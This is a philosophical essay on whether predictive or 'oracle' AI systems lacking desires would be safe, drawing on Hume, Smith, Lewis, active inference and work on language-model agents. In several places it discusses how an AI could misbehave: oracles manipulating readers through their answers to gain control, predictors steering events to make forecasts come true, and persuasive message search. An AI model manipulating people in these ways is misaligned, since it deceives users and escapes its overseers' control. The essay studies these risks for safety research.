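# Can AI Systems Without Desires Act? Prediction, Agency and the Safety of Oracle AI

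## What is the argument that an AI without desires would be safe?

An oracle AI is an AI system designed to affect the world only by answering questions. AI safety researchers have discussed the design for well over a decade, mostly as an alternative to machines that act in the world on their own judgement. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave an early account of its risks and possible controls in *Thinking inside the box*. They reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people could direct the future according to flawed goals, and that solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected. A machine that only answers questions seems to offer a way around it.

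The argument's appeal comes partly from an old idea that beliefs describe the world and desires move someone to change it. A creature with beliefs but no desires would know things and do nothing about them. If the same holds for machines, an AI that only predicts could become extremely intelligent without pursuing anything, and the usual worry about machines with bad goals would not apply. Whether this reasoning works depends heavily on what "desire" and "action" mean.

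### Oracles, tools and agents

A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle. Someone keys in a question, and the device's only output is the answer on its display. The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014).

A tool AI offers analysis or options on request and leaves people to decide and act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed Google Maps as the model for tool AI in a 2012 essay quoted in Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014). The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting or ignore it.

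An agent selects actions in pursuit of outcomes and can carry them out. A self-driving car, for example, may run the same route calculation as the map program, but it then drives the route. Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by this last step. Both work out which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool reports that action and an agent carries it out.

These categories overlap, which causes much confusion. "Oracle" describes only a system's outlet to the world. In Bostrom's book, an oracle can be a mere tool or a full agent with no outlet except its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines an oracle as an agent whose designers allow it no action except answering. Calling a system an oracle therefore doesn't settle whether it has desires. The argument from missing desires concerns a more specific category, predictors, which are systems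 or components trained to output accurate probabilities or forecasts, such as a weather-forecasting program.

Agency also comes in degrees. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide it into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (favouring some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They work at LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. A weighing scale has hardly any affordances, since it can only display weights. A chess engine is goal-directed, because it favours winning over losing. Oracle proposals limit a system's affordances, while the argument from missing desires relies on the system not being goal-directed. A system with few affordances can still be goal-directed, and one that isn't goal-directed can still have many affordances.

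### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief is like a thermometer reading, which should change if it shows 18 degrees in a room at 21. A desire is like a thermostat setting. If the thermostat is set to 21 in a room at 18, the setting stays the same and the heating warms the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true when the world is as they describe it, and desires to imperative sentences, which a change in the world fulfils. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and hoping and wishing with desire. A forecast is a kind of expectation, so a machine that produces only forecasts seems to have only belief-like states.

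People disagree about what the metaphor literally means. On one reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. On another, causal reading, the world tends to produce true beliefs, and desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. The causal reading is more useful for machines because an engineer can test it.

It also fits the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If Nora desires tea, she will tend to put the kettle on, or go to a café if she believes the kettle is broken. The theory refers to belief because a simpler version, on which any disposition to produce a result counts as desiring it, would imply that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter. Even the refined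 theory has trouble with a case from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, grows nervous, and serves in just that way. His belief helps cause the double fault, although he doesn't want it.

Regularly causing a result, then, falls short of going after it. A *desire-like state* is an internal state that makes a system tend to select outputs because they bring about some outcome. The word "because" keeps out the stutter and the double fault. The word "internal" keeps out a different shortcut: Karnofsky pointed out that one can fit a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, to any set of actions whatever, so the fact that a system's behaviour can look goal-directed on paper is weak evidence of a goal. (The thermostat is a borderline case. A fixed rule connects the setting to the switch, and nothing in the device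 represents what heating does. Little depends on how one classifies it.)

The definition leaves out feeling and consciousness, and some philosophers would object to that. Galen Strawson ties desire to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure, and holds that desiring anything requires consciousness. If Strawson is right, an unconscious machine has no desires in the strict sense, however it behaves. But a machine that chose its answers to gain control of a laboratory would be as dangerous without feelings as with them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers a highly intelligent system that pursues a goal, though it is so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires. The functional notion of desire is the one that matters for safety, and it is close to an established usage. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* observes that philosophers often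 use "desire" as a technical term for any state that motivates.

### Influence, steering and self-starting

Philosophers sometimes describe desires as states able to "initiate action". Applied to machines, that phrase can mean at least three things.

Suppose a thermometer on a chemical plant's storage tank reads above 90 degrees, and a supervisor evacuates the site in response. People would have stayed without the reading, so in one sense the thermometer started the evacuation. We can call this sense *influence*. An output has influence if it has effects in the world, whether or not the system selected the output for those effects.

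*Steering* means choosing an output because of its expected effects, and the thermometer did not do this. We can check by keeping the temperature the same and changing the consequences. The thermometer would still have shown 90 if the plant had been empty or the staff had been ordered to ignore the display. A program that had learned to display 90 because high numbers clear the building would behave differently once high numbers stopped clearing it.

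There was also no *self-starting*, which means beginning an activity without a current request or external trigger. The heat in the tank triggered the change in the display.

Other systems combine these features differently. A chess engine can wait for the opponent to move and then select the reply that leads to a win, so it steers the game without self-starting. Grace imagines the reverse, software that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books without being asked for each one. It isn't trying to achieve any particular result, and it doesn't choose books for their effect on readers. Participants in the reading group conflated the two features when they argued about tools. One thought a tool always waits and does nothing by default, while another thought the difference from an agent mostly disappears once somebody presses start. Both were talking about self-starting,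 but a system that waits for every request can still steer in each reply.

A program can also steer people entirely through words. *Superintelligence 16* compares two programs. One searches for a plan that would yield many paperclips if the user carried it out. The other searches for a message that will lead to many paperclips once the user has read it. The first program gives a high score to an excellent plan even if it sounds so unappealing that nobody would follow it, whereas the second would drop that plan for a persuasive one. Only the second program steers its reader, although both just display text.

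### The argument and where it can slip

The argument that predictors are safe concerns misalignment, which here means that a system pursues outcomes its designers or users did not intend.

1. Action requires a desire-like state.
2. A pure predictor has no desire-like state.
3. So a pure predictor initiates nothing.
4. What initiates nothing does no harm of its own.
5. So a pure predictor is safe from misalignment.

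If "action" means steering, premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a desire-like state is whatever makes a system select outputs for their results. The premise resembles the Humean theory of motivation, the view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The encyclopedia entry *Direction of Fit* says that, on Hume's view, "a desire or desire-like state is always required" in addition to any belief. If "action" means influence, premise 1 is false, as the thermometer shows. It is also false if "action" means self-starting, since a church clock strikes noon without anyone asking and without selecting the sound for its effect on the town.

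The meaning of "pure" in premise 2 can shift in much the same way as that of "initiate". If a pure predictor is defined as one with no desire-like states, the premise is true but uninformative, and the open question is whether anyone can build one. "Pure" might also mean that the training rewarded only accuracy. The premise is then a factual claim about what such training produces, and it could be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected that claim in an old reply to oracle enthusiasts, which *Superintelligence 15* reproduces. Yudkowsky argued that an AI has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick good answers out of an enormous space of possible ones, and that it needs goals to do so.

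Yudkowsky seems right that a powerful predictor needs some standard for selecting its thoughts and answers, but that standard need not concern the state of the outside world. Grace describes a machine that is told someone's plans and tries to describe their major consequences. Its output is improbably apt, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but the machine selects descriptions for their accuracy, not their effects. Accuracy and effects are harder to separate when a forecast influences what it forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a predictor that took its own effects into account could select outputs that make its estimates come true, and so steer the world in pursuit of accuracy.

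Even if we grant premises 1 and 2, step 3 establishes only that the predictor does not steer. "Initiates nothing" also suggests that the system stays idle until somebody calls on it and that what it does has no consequences, but neither claim follows from the premises.

Premise 4 is true for influence, because a thing with no effects does no harm. For steering, it is false unless the words "of its own" are read very narrowly. If the thermometer on the tank reads ten degrees low, nobody leaves, the tank bursts, and people die because of a device that steered nothing. The premise also fails for self-starting. Bostrom's book describes a "genie", an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. Such a genie never self-starts, but Bostrom regards it as more dangerous than an oracle.

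So the argument is most persuasive when "initiate" means steering in step 3 and influence in premise 4, but read that way it is invalid. It can apparently be repaired by using "initiate" to mean steering throughout. "Harm of its own" must then mean harm that a system selects its outputs to produce, or that it produces while pursuing another goal. The conclusion then follows, because a pure predictor isn't working towards anything and so will not work against people. But this conclusion is much narrower than "safe". It doesn't rule out mistaken forecasts, people using good forecasts to do harm, or predictions that change events without anyone intending it. The repaired argument also depends almost entirely on premise 2.

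### Who has relied on the argument, and who has doubted it

Karnofsky's defence of tools was close to this repaired version. He wrote that it is a category error to say such a program "wants" something, so there is no reason to expect it to trick its users. A tool might still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he claimed only that it would have no motive to deceive.

Much of the work on oracles began from the opposite expectation, that they could be dangerous even without desires. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges, and they examined methods for controlling it. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect most oracles to have a motive for seeking greater control over the world, and to pursue it by wording their answers to manipulate readers. Premise 2 is false for an oracle that is internally an agent. Bostrom's 2014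 book discusses oracles alongside genies, tools and "sovereigns" (AIs that act autonomously, potentially over the long range). He extends the doubt to tools because he worries that a sufficiently powerful search for solutions may behave much like a goal, whatever the designers intended.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) revived the argument in a more ambitious form in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it, and argued that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. In LawZero's 2026 overview, subtitled "Safe by Design, by Not Desiring", Fornasiere and colleagues write that a highly intelligent system with many affordances but no goals "has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". This is plausible as a claim about steering. They try to make premise 2 true through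 the way the system learns, rather than assuming it.

Bengio and colleagues do not treat the lack of goals as sufficient protection. They want to restrict access to the system because people could still misuse it. They also point out that an AI's forecast of an election can influence the result, even without a malicious user or a hidden goal.

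## Can beliefs move a system to act without desires?

The argument that predictors are safe starts from the claim that action requires a desire-like state. Philosophers have disputed that claim about humans since the eighteenth century, and many reject it. If a belief alone can sometimes move a person to act, then a machine with only beliefs might act too, and the argument would fail at its first step.

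### Hume's claim and Smith's argument

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason by itself never moves anyone to act. For Hume, reason traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to settle a debt, and he learns from the total how much will settle it. Learning that one thing causes another likewise doesn't move a person who is indifferent to both. But someone who dreads pain and discovers that a certain plant causes it will start to avoid the plant. The impulse to avoid it comes from the dread and, in Hume's words, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it".

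People often act without noticing any urge, though. Hume explained this by saying that some desires are calm, and "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". Kindness to children was one of his examples. People mistake calm desires for reasoning because the two feel alike. The idea of calm desires helps anyone who wants to apply the theory to machines, since it allows for desires that show up only in behavior. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever someone acts without feeling a desire, a Humean can say that the desire was a calm one.

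The doctoral thesis *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, concludes that modern Humeans need their own argument that beliefs alone cannot move us to act, because they cannot simply adopt Hume's. Hume thought that passions represent nothing, so being angry no more refers to other things than being tall does. But modern Humeans think that a desire has a content, such as *that there be tea*.

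Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, supplied the best-known one. It concerns "motivating reasons", the psychological states that explain behaviour by its purpose. (A cat meows at the door in the morning because she is hungry and wants food, to take an example from Smith, in *Ethics and the A Priori*.) In the form in which he later restated it, the argument runs:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
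2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.

So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire. Suppose Ravi is running for a bus. His goal is to be on it, but he is not on it yet. That mismatch would be a good reason to give up a belief that he was on the bus, but it is no reason to give up the goal. He runs to remove the mismatch, so the state that moves him is a desire. He also needs a belief about means, which in this case is that running will get him there in time.

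*How Moral Knowledge Motivates* disputes the opening step. A woman who keeps a promise because she thinks promises worth keeping need not be trying to bring about some further state of affairs. If "goal" means an end state of that sort, then people sometimes act for reasons without having a goal. The step holds if "goal" covers any purpose, and the thesis accepts that reading, but then the step means little more than that people who act for a reason have a purpose.

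The step from "a state that the world must fit" to "desire" is more open to question. It works only if no state is both a belief and a desire, and it needs a clear test for direction of fit. Smith tested this by looking at how a state responds to contrary evidence. A belief that the road is dry tends to vanish when the road looks wet to the driver, whereas a desire for a dry road tends to persist and to dispose her to make the road dry.

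Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, found counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on hot tarmac but still believes that the road is dry, because she knows about mirages. Limiting the test to perceptions that the driver accepts as accurate would make it circular, because accepting a perception as accurate is a way of believing something, and belief is what the test was meant to define. The counterexample for desire is a fair-weather fan who really does want the 49ers to win, but stops wanting it once they start to lose.

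Most of this is not a problem for an engineer, who does not need to define belief from scratch. An engineer can examine how a program uses a stored quantity and see whether the data change the quantity or the quantity drives the program's outputs. The counterexamples do show, however, that a state that doesn't respond to evidence isn't necessarily a desire. A forecasting program that predicts rain throughout a drought has such a state, but it is a bad forecaster and may be doing nothing to bring rain.

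### Beliefs that might move people on their own

Thomas Nagel granted that a desire accompanies every intentional act but denied that this shows much. Suppose a man is in no pain but knows that his dental anaesthetic will wear off by midnight, and he buys painkillers on the way home. He wants to buy them, but Nagel would call this a *motivated* desire, one he has because he recognised a reason. Hunger, by contrast, simply comes over people. In Nagel's view, saying that the man wanted the painkillers adds nothing to the explanation, because we would say the same of anyone who set out to buy them, whatever had moved them.

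Perhaps we would be entitled to ascribe a desire to the man whatever had moved him, but a desire may still have moved him. A Humean will point to his standing wish to avoid pain, including pain later tonight, and derive the new desire from that wish and his belief about midnight. Nagel needs a case in which no such wish plays a part. Such cases are difficult to find because nearly everyone has wishes of this kind, and they usually go unnoticed.

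John McDowell made a related argument about virtue in 1978. Suppose a kind guest at a party notices that a stranger is miserable and goes over to talk to him. For McDowell, the way the guest sees the situation can explain the whole act. Another guest, who stays where he is, sees the stranger's misery differently and need not be missing some separate desire.

A state like the kind guest's would have both directions of fit, and philosophers call such states "besires". The idea is consistent as long as the two directions concern different things. The guest's state should match the fact that the stranger needs company, and it moves her to make it true that he has some. Humeans reply that the belief can exist without the motivation. During a depression, a daughter may still believe that she ought to visit her mother but lose all inclination to go. If the belief outlasts the motivation, there were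 two states all along. Defenders of McDowell can answer that the daughter no longer sees the visit as she used to, but they would then need evidence of this other than her staying at home. Besires look more plausible in simple creatures. One signal in a frog's visual system might both register a fly and trigger the tongue, without anything in between that represents a desire for flies.

Some philosophers go further and hold that desire is a kind of belief. McCormack (2023) describes Alex Gregory's recent view that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it.

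These views are compatible with the claim that steering requires a desire-like state. A besire makes its owner select actions for their results, so it is a desire-like state in the functional sense, and so is any belief that works as Gregory describes. But the views threaten the safety argument's other premise, that a pure predictor has no desire-like state. If certain beliefs bring motivation with them, a machine trained to have accurate beliefs about everything, including what ought to happen, might acquire motives in the process. On the Humean view, the same machine could have a complete and correct theory of ethics without being motivated by it.

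Some versions of the Humean theory rule out motives of this kind more firmly than others. Smith holds that every action involves a desire, but he allows reasoning to produce that desire. Someone who comes to believe that she would want a thing if she were fully rational can acquire a desire for it from this belief, with no earlier desire among her premises. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, objects that reason could then "raise an army of new desires" against the old ones, which would make it far more than the slave of the passions that Hume described.

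Sinhababu (2009) puts forward the stronger theory in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. Its first part is that action requires a desire and a belief about means, but no other mental state. Its second part, which Sinhababu calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire was already among its premises.

Stephen Darwall offered an apparent counterexample, a woman who sees a film about the hardships of textile workers and comes away wanting to help, although no earlier desire of hers seems to explain it. Sinhababu replies that desires do more than move people. They also make good news pleasant and bad news unpleasant, direct attention, and grow stronger when something presents their object vividly. So the film may have strengthened an existing desire that people not suffer, rather than creating a new one, and her distress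 while watching would be evidence that she already had it. This seems a fair way to defend the theory, because it requires the Humean to find evidence of the hidden desire other than the action itself.

The strong version still gives the safety argument less support than one might expect. It restricts only what reasoning can do, and desires can arise in other ways. Animals acquired them through evolution, and an engineer adjusting the connections in a neural network could in principle produce them by accident. Sinhababu also presents the theory as a contingent truth about human psychology, and he leaves room for non-human agents whose minds work differently. If he is right, the theory doesn't imply that a machine without desires will do nothing.

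### Lewis's result on desires as beliefs about the good

David Lewis, in *Desire as belief*, a paper of 1988, tried to defeat one simple form of anti-Humeanism by mathematics. His imagined opponent thinks that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as the agent believes it to be good. If a thing counts as 1 when it is good and 0 when it isn't, this gives an equation:

V(A) = P(A is good)

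V(A) is how much the agent desires that A be true, and P is the agent's degree of belief. The problem is that new evidence can change the right-hand side without changing the left. In the decision theory Lewis used, V(A) is an average over the ways A might come true, each weighted by its probability given A. Evidence that rules out only ways for A to be false therefore doesn't change V(A), but it can change the probability that A is good.

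For example, suppose a professor on leave wonders whether her department has hired a candidate named Kim. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it has and a 50% chance that hiring Kim is good, and she regards the two questions as independent, so the four possible combinations each have a probability of 25%. Hiring Kim is good in one of the two combinations in which the department has hired her, so V is 1/2. This equals her degree of belief that hiring Kim is good, as the equation requires.

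A reliable friend now tells the professor that the department has hired Kim, or hiring Kim would be good, or both. This rules out the possibility that Kim is not hired and hiring her would be bad. The other three possibilities now have a probability of 1/3 each. Hiring Kim is good in two of them, so the professor's probability that it is good rises to 2/3. But it is good in only one of the two possibilities in which the department has hired her, so V remains at 1/2 and the equation fails.

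The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Learning "A, or A is good" divides the probability that A is good by the probability of what the agent learned, which raises the probability that A is good unless either probability was already 0 or 1. The friend's message is strange, but a rule for rational belief has to work for strange evidence too. Lewis's own proof used Jeffrey conditionalising, a more general rule that also covers evidence that makes nothing certain. The professor's update is a special case of it.

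In the main reply, *Desire, belief and expectation*, John Broome (1991) argued that Humeans and their opponents should both give up the equation and accept that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. For the professor, the expected goodness of hiring Kim is the probability that hiring her is good given that the department hires her, which is 1/2 both before and after the message. *Desire Expectation Invariance* later argued that this thesis is consistent with Bayesian decision theory, and that the same reasoning vindicates a generalised desire-as-belief thesis with many levels of goodness.

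According to *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, an anti-Humean could also adopt a form of causal decision theory, or say that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest that what counts as good may depend partly on the agent's own state of mind. The sentence "hiring Kim is good" could then express one proposition before the friend's message and another afterwards, so comparing them would prove nothing. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, thinks that one of the essential assumptions of Lewis's argument is false. Lewis's other critics, by contrast, have in his view mostly accepted the argument as sound and disputed its importance.

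Broome's reply is probably enough. He gives up a crude equation but keeps the claim that matters to an anti-Humean, that a rational agent's beliefs about goodness settle what the agent desires. But even if Lewis had been completely right, it would not have helped the safety argument much. Everyone in this debate is discussing an agent that ranks possibilities by V, and they disagree about how V relates to belief. A pure predictor is supposed to have no V, and the theorem does not show what such a system would do.

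### Movement that starts from a prediction

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is more directly relevant to predictors because it explains bodily movement as the result of predictions. It belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts to reduce the difference between its predictions and the input it receives.

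Suppose a woman's hand is lying on a table, a little way from a cup. Her brain predicts the signals that her muscles and joints would send if the hand were already at the cup. The signals that arrive come from a hand on the table, so there is a prediction error:

error = precision × (sensed signal − predicted signal)

Precision is the weight that the brain gives to the mismatch. The error can fall to zero in two ways. In perception, the brain changes the predicted signal until it agrees with where the hand really is. In action, it keeps the prediction and the sensed signal changes, which requires the hand to move. To get movement, the brain gives less weight to the incoming evidence that the hand is still, since otherwise that evidence would correct the prediction. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord and serves there as the set point of a reflex. The reflex contracts the muscles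 as long as their signals differ from the prediction and stops when the two agree. By then the hand is at the cup. The brain made a false prediction, and the body made it true. (A published forecast can also come true because people act on it, but that loop runs through its readers.)

If this is right, the ordinary contrast between predicting and wanting looks doubtful, as Andy Clark concluded in "Beyond Desire?" (2020). Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe his view in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* as reducing all mental states to weighted predictions. On this view, a thirsty person predicts what she would observe if she drank, the prediction conflicts with her dry mouth, and drinking removes the conflict. For Clark, desires are "varying forms and time-scales of prediction", and a desire is strong when the brain gives the corresponding prediction a high weight.

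The standard objection is the dark room problem. A creature that only tries to reduce prediction error should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because its predictions of darkness would always be right. But people in such a room get hungry and bored, and they leave. Critics say we cannot explain why they leave without adding something they want.

Defenders of the theory have usually answered that creatures have built-in, optimistic expectations that resist change. A person in the dark room expects to have a full stomach, even as she gets hungrier. The prediction error grows until she goes out to eat. In a simulation that Friston and colleagues published in 2009, the program first watched the correct sequence of movements but could not act. Once it could act, it made its observations follow the sequence it had learned to expect.

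Junker and colleagues report a good objection to this answer from Colin Klein. Suppose someone's drinking comes from the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to resist evidence, or a long spell of thirst would teach her that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But when she hears that the tap water is contaminated, the prediction ought to change at once. So it must be both unrevisable and revisable. The prediction could include an exception ("unless the water is contaminated"), but it would then need further exceptions for practically every situation she might meet. A Humean has a simpler explanation, in which her beliefs about thirst stay the same and her preference shifts from tap water to bottled drinks.

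Since 2015, Friston and others have also worked with a different kind of model, in which the agent compares whole policies, meaning possible courses of action. Each policy π has an "expected free energy" G, and the lower it is, the more likely the agent is to choose that policy. One common way of writing it is:

G(π) = KL[ Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C) ] + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

The first term is *risk*. Q(o | π) is what the agent expects to observe if it follows the policy, P(o | C) is a probability distribution over the observations it prefers, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. The second term is *ambiguity*. H is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe in a given world state s, and E averages this over the states the agent expects to reach. The agent chooses policies with probabilities proportional to e^(−G(π)).

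Preferences enter the formula only through P(o | C). This term is formally a prior expectation, the same sort of mathematical object as a belief, but it has a different role. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. To put numbers on a version of this example, suppose the agent's preferred distribution is 90% red and 10% blue. It believes that the room behind the left door is blue with 90% probability and the room behind the right door is red with 90% probability. It sees colours without error, so the ambiguity is zero. Then G is about 1.76 for the left door and 0 for the right, and the agent goes right about 85% of the time. If we swap the two numbers in P(o | C) and leave its beliefs about the rooms unchanged, it goes left about 85% of the time.

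Junker and colleagues conclude that this version of the theory is Humean after all. The standard models keep what the agent has learned about its surroundings in two tables, labelled A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third, labelled C. An agent that explores a wholly blue world will come to firmly expect blue but still want red if C lists red as preferred. The earlier version has no separate table for its stubborn expectations, and Junker and colleagues accept that it is anti-Humean. They think it has trouble explaining how agents learn what is worth pursuing.

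Some people who build the newer models disagree about how to interpret them. Thomas Parr and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an agent's preference "becomes simply a belief about what it expects to do". Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this technical sense means only a probability distribution, which has no direction of fit of its own. The architecture around it determines whether it works as a description or as a target.

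That seems right, and it matters for machines because one cannot tell that a system lacks desires by checking that everything inside it is a probability. The expectation that a hand is at the cup, when it isn't, would be an error in a system that only describes the hand, but it is a target in a system with a reflex that moves the hand to match. Even the stubborn expectations that Junker and colleagues classify as anti-Humean come close to desires in the functional sense, since they lead the creature to bring about what they specify. At the level of the single reflex they resemble a thermostat setting, which is a borderline case. So active inference isn't a clear example of description alone producing action, though it does show that a prediction needs little added to it to produce action.

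Deleting such an agent's preferences to make it harmless, by making P(o | C) the same for every observation, would not stop it from acting. If there are n possible observations, G becomes ln n minus the amount of information that the agent expects to gain about the state of the world. The policy with the lowest G is now the one from which the agent expects to learn the most. If one door leads to a room whose colour it knows and another to a room whose colour it cannot guess, the agent will tend to open the second. Junker and colleagues also make this point, saying that without preferred outcomes, the agent picks whatever reduces its uncertainty most. It still chooses actions for their results, which are observations that it has to act to get. To make it passive, a designer would have to remove the procedure that ranks policies as well as the preferences.

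### Intelligence and goals without the Humean theory

AI safety researchers often cite Hume in support of the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is truly worth doing, and that this knowledge would move it to act. If beliefs never motivate by themselves, as Hume thought, the objection fails. But Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory.

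Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them, so a machine motivated by a moral truth might still go on counting sand. High intelligence also might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a machine could excel at all of these while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully. He compares such a machine to Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan brilliantly. Finally, the dispute between Humeans and anti-Humeans would not apply to the alien kind of system mentioned earlier, which pursues a goal without recognisable beliefs or desires.

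Only the second possibility bears on predictors. An anti-Humean might expect a very capable predictor to start acting once it had learned enough about value. Bostrom's point about intelligence means this is far from inevitable, but does not rule it out.

The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence does not dictate *which* goal a system has. The safety argument requires a highly intelligent system with no goal, and Bostrom's reasons do not show whether anyone can build one. A program can work out the best way to count sand when someone asks, whether or not it wants any sand counted.

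### What "desire" has to mean

*How Moral Knowledge Motivates* examines at length a dilemma that Mark Platts put to Humeans in 1979. People often do things they feel no desire to do, such as going to a dull meeting out of duty. If "desire" means something a person can feel, experience contradicts the claim that a desire motivates every action. If Humeans insist that a desire must have been there anyway, Platts thought the claim became "utterly vacuous".

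Platts overlooked some intermediate options, as the thesis points out, but the danger is real. Donald Davidson, whose work modern Humeans often take as their starting point, counted moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions as "pro attitudes", along with urges and wants. The claim that everyone who acts for a reason has a pro attitude in this sense is hard to deny, but it is unclear what it rules out, because a belief that something is one's duty might itself be a pro attitude. Sinhababu is aware of this problem and defends the theory with a fuller notion of desire, involving pleasure, disappointment and attention, so that the theory could turn out to be wrong.

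Sinhababu's fuller notion of desire makes the first premise of the safety argument implausible for machines, because a system could fail every test for human-like desire and still pursue an outcome with great skill. A chess engine presumably doesn't delight in winning or dread losing, so it has no desires of this kind, yet it steers the game very effectively.

On the thin, functional notion, the first premise is nearly true by definition, so we can learn nothing from it about any particular machine. The argument then depends on whether a pure predictor lacks desire-like states. For language models, for instance, that depends on what training has put into them, which no theory of human motivation can settle.

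## Do language models have desire-like states?

The repaired argument for the safety of predictors depends on its second premise, that a pure predictor has no desire-like state. Language models are the obvious systems for testing this premise, because their training begins with prediction. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During initial training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that came next in a huge body of human writing.

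A *base model* has had only this training. If someone types "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with "Lima", or with five more quiz questions, since quiz questions often come in lists. Companies train most models further, on instructions and on ratings of their replies, until they behave like helpful assistants, of which ChatGPT is the best known. An agent, as used here, is a model of this kind inside a program that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row. The premise could be true of one of these systems and false of another, even if all three are built on the same network.

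### Behaviour as the test

Interpretationists, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, judge desires by behaviour. On their view, a system has a goal if we can predict it much better by treating it as rationally pursuing that goal, whatever its internal workings. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find the behavioural evidence most striking for coding agents. These agents break a task into parts, write a plan, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's request.

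Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open. The user's prompt supplies the agent's goal, the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its behaviour comes from several layers of training and instruction that may not form one coherent set of desires. These are good reasons to doubt that the agent has a mind like ours, but they matter less for safety, because a desire-like state need not originate in the agent or be permanent. An agent that pursues somebody else's goal for only one afternoon is still selecting its outputs for their results during that time.

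In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) are more confident about agents. They discuss a simulated town called Smallville, where each resident is a program built around a language model. A text file holds the resident's backstory, goals and memories, and the program feeds the important parts to the model, which writes a plan for the day. One resident, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have desires according to any viable theory that defines desires by behaviour, without requiring conscious experience.

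In Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on a language model, the best candidate for a resident's desire is a sentence in a file. If someone replaced it with a sentence about running for mayor, the resident would presumably start campaigning, though the language model would be unchanged. So the premise that a system has no desires can be false of an agent even if it is true of the model inside it.

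In *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024), Keith Frankish applies the behavioural test to chatbots. He describes asking ChatGPT where Balzac was married, and then where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where he married. The answers are easy to predict if we credit the chatbot with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and on this test it has millions of other beliefs. But Frankish finds only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, which consists of producing replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He sees no reason to say that a chatbot wants to inform or persuade anyone, because it has no needs that doing so would serve.

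If Frankish is right, a chatbot comes close to satisfying the premise, because its only goal concerns the text and not what readers do afterwards. But he also lets instructions modify the rules of the game, for example by asking for fiction or verse. If a company instructs a chatbot to talk customers out of cancelling their subscriptions, a good move in that game is a message likely to keep the customer, and the chatbot has to consider the message's effect to find one. Pointing out that chatbots have no needs doesn't solve this problem, since a coding agent has none either and we still predict it best by assuming that it is trying to make the tests pass.

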